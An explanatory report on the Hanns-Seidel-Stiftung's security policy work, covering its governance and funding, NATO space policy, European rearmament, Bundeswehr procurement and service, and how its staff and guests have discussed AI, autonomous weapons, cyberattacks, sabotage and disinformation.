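# The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's security policy work on AI, cyber and defence technology

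## What is the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, and who does its security policy work?

The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung (HSS), which some English texts call the Hanns Seidel Foundation (HSF), is a political foundation in Munich close to the Christian Social Union (CSU), the conservative party that governs Bavaria. It runs seminars for citizens, gives scholarships to students, supports development projects abroad and advises politicians. Security policy is one of its many subjects. A small division in Munich does most of the writing on it, and offices in Brussels and London maintain contacts abroad.

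The Hanns Seidel Foundation is one of Germany's party-affiliated foundations, which do political education and research. Each is close to one party but legally separate from it, and is funded mostly by the state. The foundation's English brochure, *The Work of the Hanns Seidel Foundation* (2020), puts their number at six and traces the arrangement to the failure of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. According to the brochure, a democracy needs citizens who believe in it, so the state pays several institutions with different political leanings to teach democracy.

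The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, the CSU's foundation, is named after Hanns Seidel, who became party chairman in 1955 and governed Bavaria from 1957 to 1960. The party executive decided in April 1965 to create the foundation, and it was founded in November 1966. The foundation dates itself from 1967, as in its anniversary brochure *Im Dienst von Demokratie, Frieden und Entwicklung* (2007), so both years appear in print.

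The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung is legally a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.), not a foundation with an endowment, and it depends on annual grants. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), lists about €1.2 million of its own capital at the end of 2023. Of its €72.8 million in income that year, the federal government provided €64.4 million and Bavaria €2.9 million, together about 92%. Donations brought in €111. Under the Foundation Financing Act, the party foundations apply for the federal money, and parliament sets the available sum in each year's budget law. The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's federal funding fell from €70.4 million in 2022 to €64.4 million in 2023, and it planned for €54.4 million in 2025. The accounts have no separate line for security policy, so its share of the money is unknown.

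The Hanns Seidel Foundation is legally separate from the CSU, but its leadership overlaps heavily with the party's. *Board and Members* (2026), the foundation's list as of 1 January 2026, shows a 14-member board that includes Markus Söder, Bavaria's minister-president and CSU chairman; Martin Huber, the party's secretary general; and Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister. Markus Ferber, a CSU Member of the European Parliament who works on economic and monetary policy there, has chaired the foundation since 2020. Josef Widmann has been its secretary general since November 2024; before that, he was managing director of the CSU group in the Bavarian parliament.

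German party law bars the party's chairman and treasurer from holding the equivalent posts in the foundation, so Söder can sit on the board but not lead it. The foundation states in its annual report that neither its secretary general nor its department heads hold a seat in a parliament, a government or the party executive. These employees run the daily work under a board that includes many active politicians.

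### The Russian listing

On 21 April 2025 Russia put the foundation on its list of "undesirable organizations". OVD-Info, a Russian group that documents political repression, says in its database entry *Hanns Seidel Foundation* that the reason is unknown. Since 2015 the Russian authorities have been able to give this status to foreign and international organisations that they consider a threat to the constitutional order, defence or state security. According to OVD-Info, the Prosecutor General's Office decides in coordination with the Foreign Ministry.

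A listed organisation may not operate in Russia, and anyone the authorities find to be affiliated with it faces up to four years in prison. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blacklists Brigham Young University and German NGO as ‘Undesirable’* (2025) describes these penalties in its coverage of two other bodies that Russia blacklisted the same month.

Russia has listed many other organisations, so its listing of the foundation does not show that it objected to anything in particular the foundation wrote about defence. When Russia listed the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a Berlin think tank, in March 2025, DGAP (2025) counted 207 organisations on the list, 27 of them German. According to osna.fm's *Russia Labels Rosa-Luxemburg Foundation 'Undesirable'*, Russia had already listed four other party-affiliated foundations: the Greens' in May 2022, then those of the Social Democrats, the Free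 Democrats and the CDU, in that order, between March and August 2024.

The effect on the foundation's operations was probably modest. Its 2020 brochure showed a Moscow office, but its office list of 1 April 2025, three weeks before the Russian decision, had none. The main risk is to Russians who work with the foundation. DW's *Russia declares German foundation 'undesirable'* (2024) reported that when the Free Democrats' foundation received the same status that year, its board warned that working with an undesirable organisation "poses a high risk", particularly for Russian partners. A researcher living in Russia would also run that risk by cooperating with the foundation in Munich.

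### Who works on security

The Academy for Politics and Current Affairs (*Akademie für Politik und Zeitgeschehen*, or "the Academy") does the foundation's policy analysis. The foundation describes it as a think tank that brings politicians together with people from research, business and the media and passes the results to decision-makers. Diane Robers heads the Academy, according to *Aligning industrial policy, defence, and SMEs* (Ostlender, 2026), an event report from the Brussels office. Her appointment is fairly recent, since the January 2025 organisation chart still showed Jutta Möhringer in charge of both the Academy and the scholarship programme.

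Andrea Rotter leads the Academy's Foreign and Security Policy Division. AGI's *Andrea Rotter*, a profile by the American-German Institute in Washington, lists her current projects as Germany's strategic culture, the transformation of NATO since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the link between geopolitical rivalry and space security. The profile does not list AI among these projects, but AI does fall within the division's wider programme. In 2024 that programme included the effects of "new disruptive technologies" on security and defence policy, according to a note in the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's magazine, *Frieden am Ende* (2024).

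The foundation has a separate division for new technologies and social transformation, whose earlier title included digitalisation, AI and health. Maria Geyer, who joined Rotter's division in August 2022, was working for both divisions in 2024. In January 2025 the technology division had no head, a post that an AI specialist might have filled, and the foundation's security specialist had other research priorities.

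The offices abroad belong to a different part of the foundation, the Institute for European and Transatlantic Dialogue, which maintains contacts in European countries and North America and with the EU and NATO. Christian Forstner heads the Brussels office, according to the contact details under Ostlender's report; a year earlier, Thomas Leeb held that post and Forstner ran the Washington office. The April 2025 office list gives Michael Richter for London. The foundation's Institute for Political Education also has a division for international affairs and security, which organises seminars for the general public.

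The Academy accounts for a small part of the foundation's work. In 2024 it held 34 events with 1,322 participants, while the foundation as a whole held 5,150 events with almost 689,000 participants, most of them in development projects. The institute responsible for Europe and North America held 570 events. These figures cover every subject, so the number of events on defence must be lower.

Some terms used in this field need defining. The Bundeswehr is Germany's armed forces. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Hybrid threats are hostile acts below the threshold of open war, such as cyberattacks, sabotage, espionage and disinformation. Rotter (2019), in *70 Jahre NATO*, gave the example of an attacker who disrupts a country's power or water supply without firing a shot. Dual-use technology, such as AI, drones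 and satellites, has both civilian and military uses. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of Europe, to control the data, cloud services and software it depends on.

### What they publish and host

Rotter's article on NATO appeared in issue 484 of *Politische Studien* ("Political Studies"), the foundation's journal, for the alliance's 70th anniversary in April 2019. It is typical of the journal in that it runs to about ten pages with endnotes, surveys the alliance's problems from Russia to China, and makes recommendations. The magazine *Politicus* is lighter, with interviews, commentaries and a debate page. Its second issue of 2024, *Frieden am Ende* ("Peace at an End"), dealt with security, and its first of 2026 with migration and asylum.

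The foundation also publishes short papers and writes others with partner institutes. The papers on security include one from 2021 on space and one from 2026 on European rearmament.

Much of the rest of the work consists of discussions, of which the public sees only a summary. On 25 March 2026 the Brussels office held an expert discussion at the Bavarian Representation, the state's mission to the EU, with people from the European Parliament, the Commission and business. On 7 April it held a breakfast in the Parliament on small and medium-sized firms in the defence supply chain. Ostlender, the programme manager, summarised both in one article arranged by theme, so it is often unclear at which meeting a remark was made.

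The foundation's work also includes delegation visits. On 3 December 2024 it received Polish senators and academics in Munich for a programme on German-Polish relations and the coming federal election, and another delegation visit took place in July 2026. The foundation says such dialogue is meant to build mutual understanding and trust, which may be why the visits leave less of a written record than its publications.

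### Whose view a text carries

A statement on the foundation's website may come from its chairman, a staff researcher, an outside author or a guest at a breakfast event in Brussels. These sources deserve very different weight as evidence of the foundation's position.

The officers, meaning the board and department heads such as Robers, come closest to speaking for the institution. In the editorial to *Frieden am Ende*, which he signed as chairman, Ferber called the half-hearted reaction to Russia's occupation of Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014 a serious mistake. He stated an institutional position more explicitly, though on migration, in the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's *Politicus 1/2026* (2026), where he wrote that "we" want to promote an asylum policy that treats order as a precondition of humanity.

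Ferber's double role makes it harder to tell in which capacity he is speaking. Ostlender introduces him as a "CSU economic and financial expert" where he calls for an honest assessment of Europe's industrial capabilities, so he may well have been speaking as a parliamentarian. In the same article, Robers is clearly speaking as head of the Academy when she says that differing rules for civilian and military uses make it hard for smaller firms to enter the dual-use market.

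Papers and articles signed by staff members are weaker evidence of the foundation's own views. Rotter and Geyer argued in *Frieden am Ende* that Germany must invest more in security and defence over the long term. They wrote as employees, in their employer's magazine and on its main theme, and nothing suggests that the board disagreed. But the foundation states in the annual report that signed contributions do not necessarily reflect the publisher's opinion. It is therefore safer to credit Rotter and Geyer by name and to treat a view as the foundation's own only where an officer has adopted it.

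Outside authors are easier to misread as speaking for the foundation, because its logo is on the cover. Stefan Meister, a Russia specialist at the German Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in the same issue that "we" had not done what was necessary to increase the production of weapons and ammunition, meaning the West, not the foundation. Similarly, when the foundation supports a paper that others write, its support is evidence that it found the subject and the authors worth backing, but the authors are responsible for the argument.

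Guests at events have the loosest ties to the foundation. According to Ostlender, Nicolás Pascual de la Parte, who coordinates the European People's Party group's work in the Parliament's defence committee, said at one of the two Brussels discussions that a genuine European internal market for defence is crucial. The foundation invited him and published the remark, and the CSU belongs to the same European party. This is some evidence that the foundation sympathises with his view, but it does not commit the foundation to it.

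Event reports also contain statements that are not attributed to anyone. Ostlender writes that less fragmentation in the single market "is seen as a prerequisite" for greater efficiency but does not say who holds this view, and her conclusion includes an unattributed call for an energy and defence union. Such passages are probably her own summary of the general view at the event, which would make them the words of a staff member and not a resolution of the foundation.

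## What does it want from NATO, European rearmament and the Bundeswehr?

The foundation's staff, partners and guests have made many defence policy demands, and its chairman, Markus Ferber, has adopted only some of them. He wants European states to buy weapons jointly, and the Academy wants compulsory service for young adults. The more detailed proposals are Andrea Rotter's on NATO's role in space and those of a London researcher whose work on rearmament the foundation supported.

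### NATO in space

In March 2021 Rotter spoke about space to a subcommittee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together lawmakers from the member states. She published the talk that May as a paper, *Geopolitische Rivalität im Weltraum* ("Geopolitical Rivalry in Space"; Rotter 2021). The paper explains that modern forces communicate, gather intelligence and navigate by satellite, and need free access to space for operations of every kind. This makes satellites one of their greatest weaknesses, because an enemy who disables them can disrupt forces on land, at sea and in the air.

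Rotter expected the danger to grow. More than 70 states had space programmes, and she put the number of active satellites at about 3,300, with more than 100,000 expected within decades. That means more chances for collisions and misunderstandings. The law had hardly changed since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in space. It does not ban conventional weapons there, or missiles fired at satellites from the ground or aircraft.

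NATO had declared space an operational domain in 2019 and set up a coordination centre at Ramstein in Germany. But it owned no satellites and relied on those of a few members, above all the United States. Rotter considered the declaration and the centre important first steps, but wanted the allies to agree on how serious the threat was and then settle two legal questions.

One question is how Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which defines the territory that the alliance defends, applies to satellites. It clearly covers a ground station on a member's soil, but a satellite in orbit is not over any one country for long. The other question is how the allies should apply Article 5, the promise of mutual defence. They can judge an attack fairly easily if an enemy blows up a satellite, but a proportionate response is much less clear if the enemy jams or hacks it for an hour and it then works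 again.

Rotter wanted NATO to put its answers into a space doctrine and publish it, so that opponents would know what to expect. Her other requests were more practical:

- The allies should agree on rules for responsible behaviour in space and promote them internationally, starting with a ban on anti-satellite tests that create debris.
- They should share more intelligence and include space in all planning, operations, exercises and war games.
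- NATO should hold regular high-level talks with Washington, send liaison officers to the American space commands and take part in American war games.
- Members should improve their tracking of objects in orbit and make their satellites harder to disable.
- Governments should work more closely with commercial firms, since many space applications are dual-use. She thought the European members had catching up to do here.

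NATO met some of these requests, at least in part. At their Brussels summit on 14 June 2021, less than three weeks after the paper appeared, its leaders declared that an attack to, from or within space could trigger Article 5. They would decide case by case, which leaves the question of the hacked satellite open. NATO had kept its 2019 space policy secret, but in January 2022 it published an overarching one.

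Rotter had taken a broader view in her 2019 article on NATO's 70th anniversary. She urged the allies to settle on a few priorities, because 29 states with different interests could not do everything. She wanted a strategy with verifiable goals for the Middle East and North Africa, and a debate about what European industry's dependence on China meant for the alliance's security. The treaty banning land-based medium-range missiles was about to collapse, and she thought the allies should openly discuss every option, including new American nuclear missiles in Europe. She considered European independence from the United States unrealistic for years to come and wanted Europeans to fill their military gaps in ways that complemented NATO.

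### The 2026 rearmament paper

The Centre for European Reform's *Rearming Europe for deterrence* (2026) examines what Europeans could do quickly in response to the United States reducing its conventional forces in NATO. Armida van Rij, a senior research fellow at the think tank, wrote it after the centre and the foundation's London office held a workshop in March with experts, officials and people from industry. The London office helped pay for the paper, and the byline credits the office's director, Michael Martin Richter, as a contributor. The foundation calls it a joint paper, but van Rij states that the views are the author's own.

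Several European intelligence agencies believe that Russia may attack a NATO state by 2030 to test the alliance. European allies and Canada have responded by spending $574 billion on defence in 2025, but according to van Rij, this has not yet made their forces ready to fight. Germany spent $97.7 billion in 2024, yet its army was less ready in 2025 than in 2022. Ministers prefer buying new equipment to maintaining what they have, and decades of underinvestment have left shortages of spare parts. Too few people are trained to operate the equipment that works.

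Van Rij wants governments to audit which units could "fight tonight" and share the results within NATO. Van Rij then wants them to spend more on maintenance, ammunition and training, and on roads and bridges strong enough for NATO's heavy vehicles.

Van Rij proposes a compromise in which governments buy European by default where factories have capacity or can expand quickly, as with ammunition, drones and some air defence. For urgent needs that European firms cannot meet in time, governments should buy from allies outside Europe and try to obtain technology or investment in return. European NATO members bought about 52% of their equipment from European suppliers between February 2022 and September 2024, and 34% from the United States. American suppliers are no longer reliably fast either, because Washington delayed European orders to refill its own stocks after three months of war with Iran.

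Van Rij's main argument for drones is that they are cheap. Europe has fewer soldiers than it needs, and large numbers of unmanned systems could partly make up for that, especially early in a crisis, though not in a long war. Ukrainian soldiers modify drones by hand at the front, 3D-print parts and send the changes back to the manufacturer for the next version. To allow such improvements elsewhere, van Rij recommends modular equipment, which lets an army replace one component without replacing the whole weapon.

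Software is another cheap improvement. Ukraine uses it to connect old and incompatible equipment, and its Kropyva program helps gunners aim more precisely by correcting for differences in propellant charges. Most European ministries still buy hardware once and do not plan for continuous updates. Van Rij notes that updates also make buyers dependent on whoever supplies and controls them, which matters when the supplier is American.

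Ukraine speeds up procurement by letting brigades buy some of their own equipment. Van Rij does not recommend copying this fully in peacetime, because it weakens control over public money and loses the savings from large orders. He would allow it for urgent, inexpensive and non-lethal items. The workshop participants blamed much of the high cost of European equipment on elaborate formal requirements. This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how much money or time simpler requirements would save.

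AI comes up only as a skill in short supply, alongside robotics, data analysis and cyber security. The world lacks 4.76 million cyber security workers. Van Rij wants faster security clearances so that civilians with such skills can move into defence. The armed forces should also pay better, improve housing, let people move between military and civilian careers, and drop strict fitness tests for jobs such as operating drones. The rest of the population could learn to spot false news, report suspicious drones and protect their computers.

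None of this will last without public support, because more money for defence may mean less for public services. Van Rij wants governments to release more declassified intelligence about the threat and to show households what Russia's war already costs them and how much more a wider war would cost.

### The Brussels launch

The foundation and the think tank presented the paper in Brussels on 9 June 2026. The speakers disagreed more about how much of Europe's extra effort should happen outside NATO than about whether Europe should do more.

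Christophe Gomart, a Member of the European Parliament and former head of French military intelligence, argued for European independence. *Beyond Industry*, the foundation's report on the event (Ostermeier 2026), quotes him as saying that the United States has gone from "protector" to "predator". He warned that each country might rearm on its own, and urged governments to spend European money on European weapons. He said some defence firms use less than a third of their production capacity. He also called for a European cloud and noted that Europe still has no early-warning system of its own against ballistic missiles, a gap in the field that Rotter had written about five years earlier.

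Gomart's most far-reaching proposal was for the EU to create a "European War Headquarters" to match NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium. It would do so by merging its military staff with Eurocorps, a multinational headquarters in Strasbourg.

Graham Webber, the defence counsellor at Britain's mission to NATO, doubted that Europeans could reproduce anything as large and complex as NATO's command structure, and asked which country would lead it. He said the United States would probably remain the alliance's strongest conventional power even after deep cuts, with capabilities that Europeans want and need. He accepted that Europe must manage with less American help, but said "pure protectionism isn't the answer".

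As Ostermeier reports the exchange, Webber had the stronger argument on the headquarters, since the report does not include Gomart's answer to the question of leadership. Andrius Avizius of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly pointed to another route, noting that two of NATO's joint force commands, in Norfolk and Naples, were already passing to European leadership. But this does not answer Gomart's deeper worry, because a European officer can run a NATO command and still depend on American satellites, weapons and political consent.

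Benjamin Hartmann, who works for the EU's defence commissioner, said that an ammunition maker that wants to expand a plant can wait more than four years for a permit. A proposal would give the authorities 60 days to decide on a defence project, and the permit would count as granted if they missed the deadline. The Commission, the member states and the Parliament were still negotiating the proposal in June 2026.

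Hartmann and Gomart described different bottlenecks. A factory running at a third of its capacity needs orders more than a building permit, while faster permits help a firm that is already producing all it can. Both situations probably exist in Europe, and neither speaker said which is more common.

Ionela Ciolan works at the Wilfried Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party. She wanted a European Security Council in which governments, including those of Britain, Norway and Ukraine, would take defence decisions together. She also wanted the EU to prepare to use its own mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the EU Treaty, alongside NATO's Article 5. In an attack, the EU could, for example, coordinate crisis management and protect critical infrastructure. In the worst case, if NATO could not reach consensus, Europe would need its own defence union.

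Ferber gave welcome remarks at the event, according to the organisers' page, *CER/HSF discussion on 'Rearming Europe'* (Centre for European Reform, 2026). Ostermeier quotes him as saying that whether Europe needs to rearm "is now settled" and that the real question is how. Ostermeier does not quote him on American weapons, a European headquarters or a Security Council.

Ferber had been more specific two years earlier, in a signed commentary in the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's magazine *Frieden am Ende* (2024). He wrote that Europe must become able to act independently of the United States. Member states would continue to pay for their own defence, but they should coordinate their spending through the EU and buy equipment in joint projects. He expected this to save money, help forces work together and strengthen European industry. He thought only the EU could coordinate this, as a complement to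 NATO. His position on procurement is close to Gomart's, though his commentary does not propose a new headquarters or say that governments should stop buying American weapons.

### Money and equipment for the Bundeswehr

The foundation has published demands for a better-equipped Bundeswehr for at least a decade, many of them by CSU politicians and other guests. Florian Hahn, then the CSU parliamentary group's spokesman on foreign and security policy, wrote *Was die Bundeswehr jetzt braucht* ("What the Bundeswehr Needs Now") in May 2016 (Hahn 2016). He reported that one mountain infantry battalion was supposed to have 522 night-vision devices of a certain type but had 96, of which three were available for use. He wanted reliable long-term funding instead of quick injections of cash, a flexible upper limit on the number of soldiers, and more IT specialists. He also wanted a review of the strict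 legal limits on using the Bundeswehr inside Germany, for example after a terrorist attack.

The government's new defence white paper set out a more ambitious German security policy. But in *Das neue Weißbuch und die gegenwärtige sicherheitspolitische Debatte in Deutschland*, Rotter (2016) called the white paper a conceptual "postscript" to a change that had begun in practice some time before.

Hahn made much the same complaint about money in 2024, when the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung interviewed him for *Frieden am Ende* together with Carlo Masala, a professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. By then Hahn was defence spokesman for the CDU and CSU, which were in opposition in the federal parliament. He said that banks would not lend arms makers the money to expand unless the government placed firm orders, and that from 2028 the defence budget would be at least €50 billion a year short of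 NATO's 2% target.

Masala criticised a 1981 rule that requires parliament's budget committee to approve every Bundeswehr purchase above €25 million before the ministry can sign the contract. He wanted a much higher threshold. When the foundation's interviewers asked about missing capabilities in drones, AI and space, both interviewees talked only about the budget.

Serving officers made some of the most concrete complaints in the same magazine. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commanded a tank division, said its radios were analogue models from 1986. He wanted affordable defences against cheap drones and asked why European armies did not all buy the same vehicle, even if it met only 85% of each army's wishes. German rules barred his soldiers from putting a wheel from a Dutch Boxer armoured vehicle on a German one without certification. Lieutenant General Andreas Marlow called for new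 air and drone defences and said IT specialists were scarce.

The government has since begun to change the procurement system. *Fünf Weichenstellungen für die materielle Verteidigungsbereitschaft Deutschlands* (Helbig 2026), a paper from the Bundeswehr University, lists a law to speed up planning and procurement, a new Bundeswehr innovation centre and a planned reform of the procurement office. Helbig argues that these measures will work fully only if the government coordinates them.

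### Soldiers and compulsory service

Hahn wrote in 2016 that the limit of 185,000 soldiers set in 2011 was too low. Ten years later the Bundeswehr still had about 185,000, according to van Rij, and the government wanted to reach 260,000 by 2035 and increase reservists from 60,000 to 200,000. Germany's defence ministry announced in April 2026 that the country would take on more conventional military responsibility for Europe, which makes the shortage more pressing.

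The foundation has gone further on compulsory service than on equipment. In *Allgemeine Dienstpflicht* (2025) ("General Compulsory Service"), its Academy proposes that young adults must serve in the Bundeswehr, civil protection, social care or another field, such as the environment or sport. The duty would apply to men and women, including foreigners who live permanently in Germany. They would receive fair pay and largely choose when and where to serve. The Academy proposes introducing the duty in stages, and suggests bringing back military service and its civilian alternative as one way to prepare.

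These proposals appear in unsigned conclusions, after short statements by guests. Ferber's signed statement alongside them is more cautious. He supports a shared period of service for young adults, developed with them and the organisations that would employ them, but does not call it compulsory. The paper came from the Academy's divisions for economics and social cohesion, not from Rotter's, which may explain why it treats military needs as one of several reasons for service.

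The guests mostly supported the idea, though Ferdinand Weber, a lawyer at the University of Göttingen, noted it would require a constitutional change. Grzegorz Nocko of the Robert Bosch Academy thought attractive conditions mattered more than whether service was compulsory. The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung also cites a November 2025 poll in which 75% of Germans, and 68% of those aged 18 to 29, favoured a "social" period of at least six months at some point in life. The poll is weak evidence of support for military service, which was not mentioned in the quoted question.

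The Academy says compulsory service would meet the Bundeswehr's need for personnel, but it does not explain how. If young people can largely choose where they serve, too few may choose the army. Generals von Butler and Marlow were both open to compulsory service in 2024 but left the decision to politicians. Von Butler pointed out that the Bundeswehr would first need accommodation and a way to train conscripts on complex weapons.

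Van Rij is more sceptical of compulsion, warning that forcing unwilling young people to serve could deepen opposition to rearmament. Van Rij prefers the Swedish and Norwegian model, in which the forces select motivated applicants and offer places to about 20% of 18-year-olds. Sweden also has too few instructors, so even this model would not quickly give Germany the soldiers it wants.

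## What has it said about military AI, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and hybrid threats?

The foundation's staff and guests have mostly discussed AI as a technology that Europe should be able to build. They have written much more about how Germany should withstand cyberattacks, sabotage and power cuts. Its own staff have concentrated on civil protection, while an outside author wrote its most detailed analysis of cyberattacks.

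### AI as an industrial problem

The two Brussels discussions in March and April 2026 treated AI as one of several technologies that Europe should not leave entirely to foreign suppliers. Ostlender reports that the European Commission wants to protect "bottleneck areas" in global supply chains, such as semiconductors, AI, cloud infrastructure and security-relevant digital systems. Other countries can use Europe's dependence on such technologies as political leverage. The Commission wants Europe to have enough capacity of its own in these fields to act, though not to be self-sufficient. This goal conflicts to some extent with keeping markets open. Ostlender does not name the official who presented the Commission's view.

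According to Ostlender, Europe has strong research and skilled workers but often fails to turn research results into products on a large scale. National markets remain separate and companies struggle to raise enough capital to grow. In defence, governments add to the problem by running their own projects to their own standards, so manufacturers cannot cut costs through long production runs. Sandro Knezović, who spoke on 25 March, also blamed unclear political signals, which discourage companies from investing.

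Smaller firms adapt quickly to new technology, which makes them valuable suppliers as development cycles get shorter. But bureaucracy, fragmented markets and a lack of finance hurt them more than they hurt large companies. The differing civilian and military rules that Robers criticised add to the burden, because a small company that wants to sell one dual-use product to both kinds of customer must comply with both sets of rules. For example, the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems made exclusively for military purposes, but applies if the company also sells the same system for civilian use. Robers also said that even well-designed funding programmes lose much of their effect when firms face too much paperwork.

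This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and certification over many contracts. But Ostlender gives no figures or cases, and does not report which rules Robers would change. Some of the differences also have good reasons, since civilian rules protect consumers, for example, while military ones protect secrets and limit exports.

Ostlender again mentions AI, alongside quantum and space technology, as a field in which military research can lead to civilian products. The article does not discuss what armed forces should use AI for.

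### Cloud services and data

The French general Christophe Gomart gave a more military reason for technological independence at the June 2026 panel in Brussels. According to Ostermeier, he wanted Europe to prioritise digital sovereignty and ownership of strategic data because of hybrid warfare and threats to critical infrastructure. He said Europe should build its own cloud as quickly as possible.

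Gomart was concerned about who controls Europe's data in a crisis, while the Commission had focused largely on industrial capacity in the spring. If a ministry or a power company stores its data with an American provider, its access depends on that provider and its regulator, the US government, which Gomart no longer trusts. Van Rij warned about software updates for weapons for the same reason.

Ostermeier does not report who would build Gomart's cloud, what it would cost or which data it would hold. The cloud alone would not end Europe's dependence. The Commission counts semiconductors as a separate bottleneck, and a European cloud running on imported chips would still need foreign suppliers.

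### Autonomous weapons

Searches of the foundation's papers, journal issues and event reports found no statement on human control of weapons, target selection or a ban on autonomous weapons, but the searches did not cover everything it has published.

In 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the CSU's sister party, the CDU, published *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for Defence and Resilience") by Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues. The paper argues that the Bundeswehr must actively use AI and develop it with industry if it wants to deter an attack. It grew out of an October 2025 workshop with 53 participants from Germany and Estonia. Three of its four authors work at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, so it does not necessarily represent the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's view, and it is not evidence of what the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung thinks.

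The paper proposes using AI to let one soldier control many drones. It also proposes weapons that can decide and attack by themselves within an "engagement box", an area the armed forces define in advance. Such weapons would react faster and be less vulnerable to jamming. A human could step in but would not have to approve every attack, so these would be autonomous weapon systems in the usual sense.

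Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues insist that humans must remain responsible. They want binding rules on who may take decisions and override the system, and records that investigators can check afterwards. They would hold developers, operators and users liable for errors. In their English summary in *More AI for Defence and Resilience*, Beitzinger, Gehringer and Spreen write that only AI can repel AI-supported attacks in every domain.

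However, being responsible for an attack is different from controlling it. A commander who activates a weapon can be liable for everything it does, even if nobody chose the particular target. In an earlier Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung volume, the researcher Frank Sauer set a stricter standard. He too wanted to keep legal responsibility intact, but he also wanted to avoid, as far as possible, delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, and not to run military operations at machine speed across the board. The 2026 paper fits the first aim much better than the other two, because speed is one of its main arguments for autonomy.

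The Bundeswehr has already decided to equip units with loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. But it still seems to treat AI mainly as an addition to traditional weapons and concepts, according to *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* (Werner 2026), a study from the Bundeswehr's own think tank in Hamburg.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding.

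### Cyberattacks and sabotage

The Hanns Seidel Foundation's *Strategic Vulnerabilities* (2025) is an analysis by Frank Umbach, an energy security specialist at the University of Bonn who also advises NATO. Umbach argues that European governments concentrated on cyberattacks for years and neglected physical sabotage. They were thinking of Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, which left almost 300,000 people without electricity for six hours. He says that since 2024 Russia has moved from spying on European infrastructure to sabotaging it, using criminals, extremists and members of the Russian diaspora.

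An attack on one target can easily affect others. On 24 February 2022, Russia attacked the KA-SAT satellite network to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. The attack also affected civilians inside NATO, cutting off internet users across Central Europe and disabling the remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. It resembles the hacked satellite case that Rotter had raised the year before.

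Umbach considers the energy sector especially vulnerable, and its failure especially damaging because all other infrastructure needs electricity. Many power plants use outdated control systems, and electricity companies lack cyber security experts. Solar power adds another risk, because more than 200 of Europe's 338 gigawatts of solar capacity depend on Chinese inverters, which convert the panels' electricity for use in the grid. Some of these inverters may contain undocumented communication channels that allow remote access. Experts estimate that an attacker could disrupt a region's supply by controlling three or four gigawatts, less than 2% of the capacity that depends on these inverters. Lithuania has passed a law to block remote access to Chinese inverters at larger installations.

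Undersea cables are also vulnerable. About 95% of international internet traffic passes through roughly 200 major cables, and at least 11 internet and power cables had been damaged between early 2024 and the time of writing. Navies cannot patrol all of them, so Umbach suggests supplementing patrols with autonomous aircraft and underwater vehicles, and with AI that analyses data from satellites, radar and sonar. This is one of the few military uses of AI described in the foundation's publications, and it involves surveillance more than weapons.

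Umbach does not expect military protection to be enough, and puts more weight on repairing damage quickly. Europe has only four cable ships, all privately owned, so he wants governments to consider leasing, co-financing or nationalising some. He also calls for cable reserves, mandatory sensors in new infrastructure and a clear division of responsibilities between the authorities and the companies that operate about 80% of Europe's critical infrastructure.

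He blames much of the sabotage on Russia, China and groups working for them, but acknowledges that attribution is difficult. A suspicious ship near a broken cable does not prove that a government ordered the damage. This uncertainty hardly weakens the case for repair ships and spare cable, because they would be just as useful after an accident.

The foundation had already addressed Russian cyberattacks in November 2022, at a two-day conference on EU strategy. The main goal was to draft recommendations for countering cyber threats and disinformation, according to *Conference on European Resilience to Russian Cyber Attacks* (2022), an announcement by the European technology think tank interface. It is unclear whether the participants agreed on any recommendations.

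### Disinformation

In September 2025, the foundation and the Center for Conflict Prevention and Early Warning held a round table in Bucharest on disinformation. Iulian Chifu, the centre's president, said that disinformation damages trust between citizens and governments. He wanted European countries to cooperate more closely, answer false claims with evidence and teach people to resist them.

Darko Trifunović, who directs the Institute for National and International Security (INIS) in Belgrade, described EU candidate countries such as Moldova, Georgia and Serbia as laboratories for Russian disinformation. He argued that the disinformation there is meant to keep them from moving closer to the EU and NATO. He said that Russian campaigns exploit historical myths, economic insecurity and conspiracy theories about the West.

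Trifunović also coined the word "Rusopathophilia" for sympathetic or romantic views of Russia that result from such campaigns. The concept is hard to use as evidence, because people may sympathise with Russia for other reasons, including religion and family history. The account of the meeting comes from INIS (2025), where both men are fellows. It includes little about the other speakers and nothing about the foundation's conclusions.

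### The line between the police and the armed forces

Drones and cyberattacks can make it hard to tell a crime from an act of war. The foundation raised this problem at its July 2026 programme in Munich for young politicians and experts from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Ostermeier reports in *Benelux Delegation Discusses European Defence Policy* that the participants and officials from Bavaria's interior ministry discussed how internal and external security can no longer be clearly separated.

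A drone over a power station could belong to a hobbyist, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and the authorities may have to act before they know which. In Germany, who operates it affects who is allowed to respond, because the country has kept its police and armed forces strictly apart since the experience of National Socialism. Ostermeier writes that hybrid threats are therefore often a greater challenge for Germany than for other countries, and that Germans are again debating the separation. He does not report that the ministry's officials proposed to change it.

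The CSU politician Florian Hahn had gone further in 2016, when he called for a review of the legal limits on using the Bundeswehr inside Germany. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's 2026 paper describes a related problem, that unclear responsibilities weaken Germany's defences against drones at home. It calls for easier data exchange between the bodies responsible for internal and external security.

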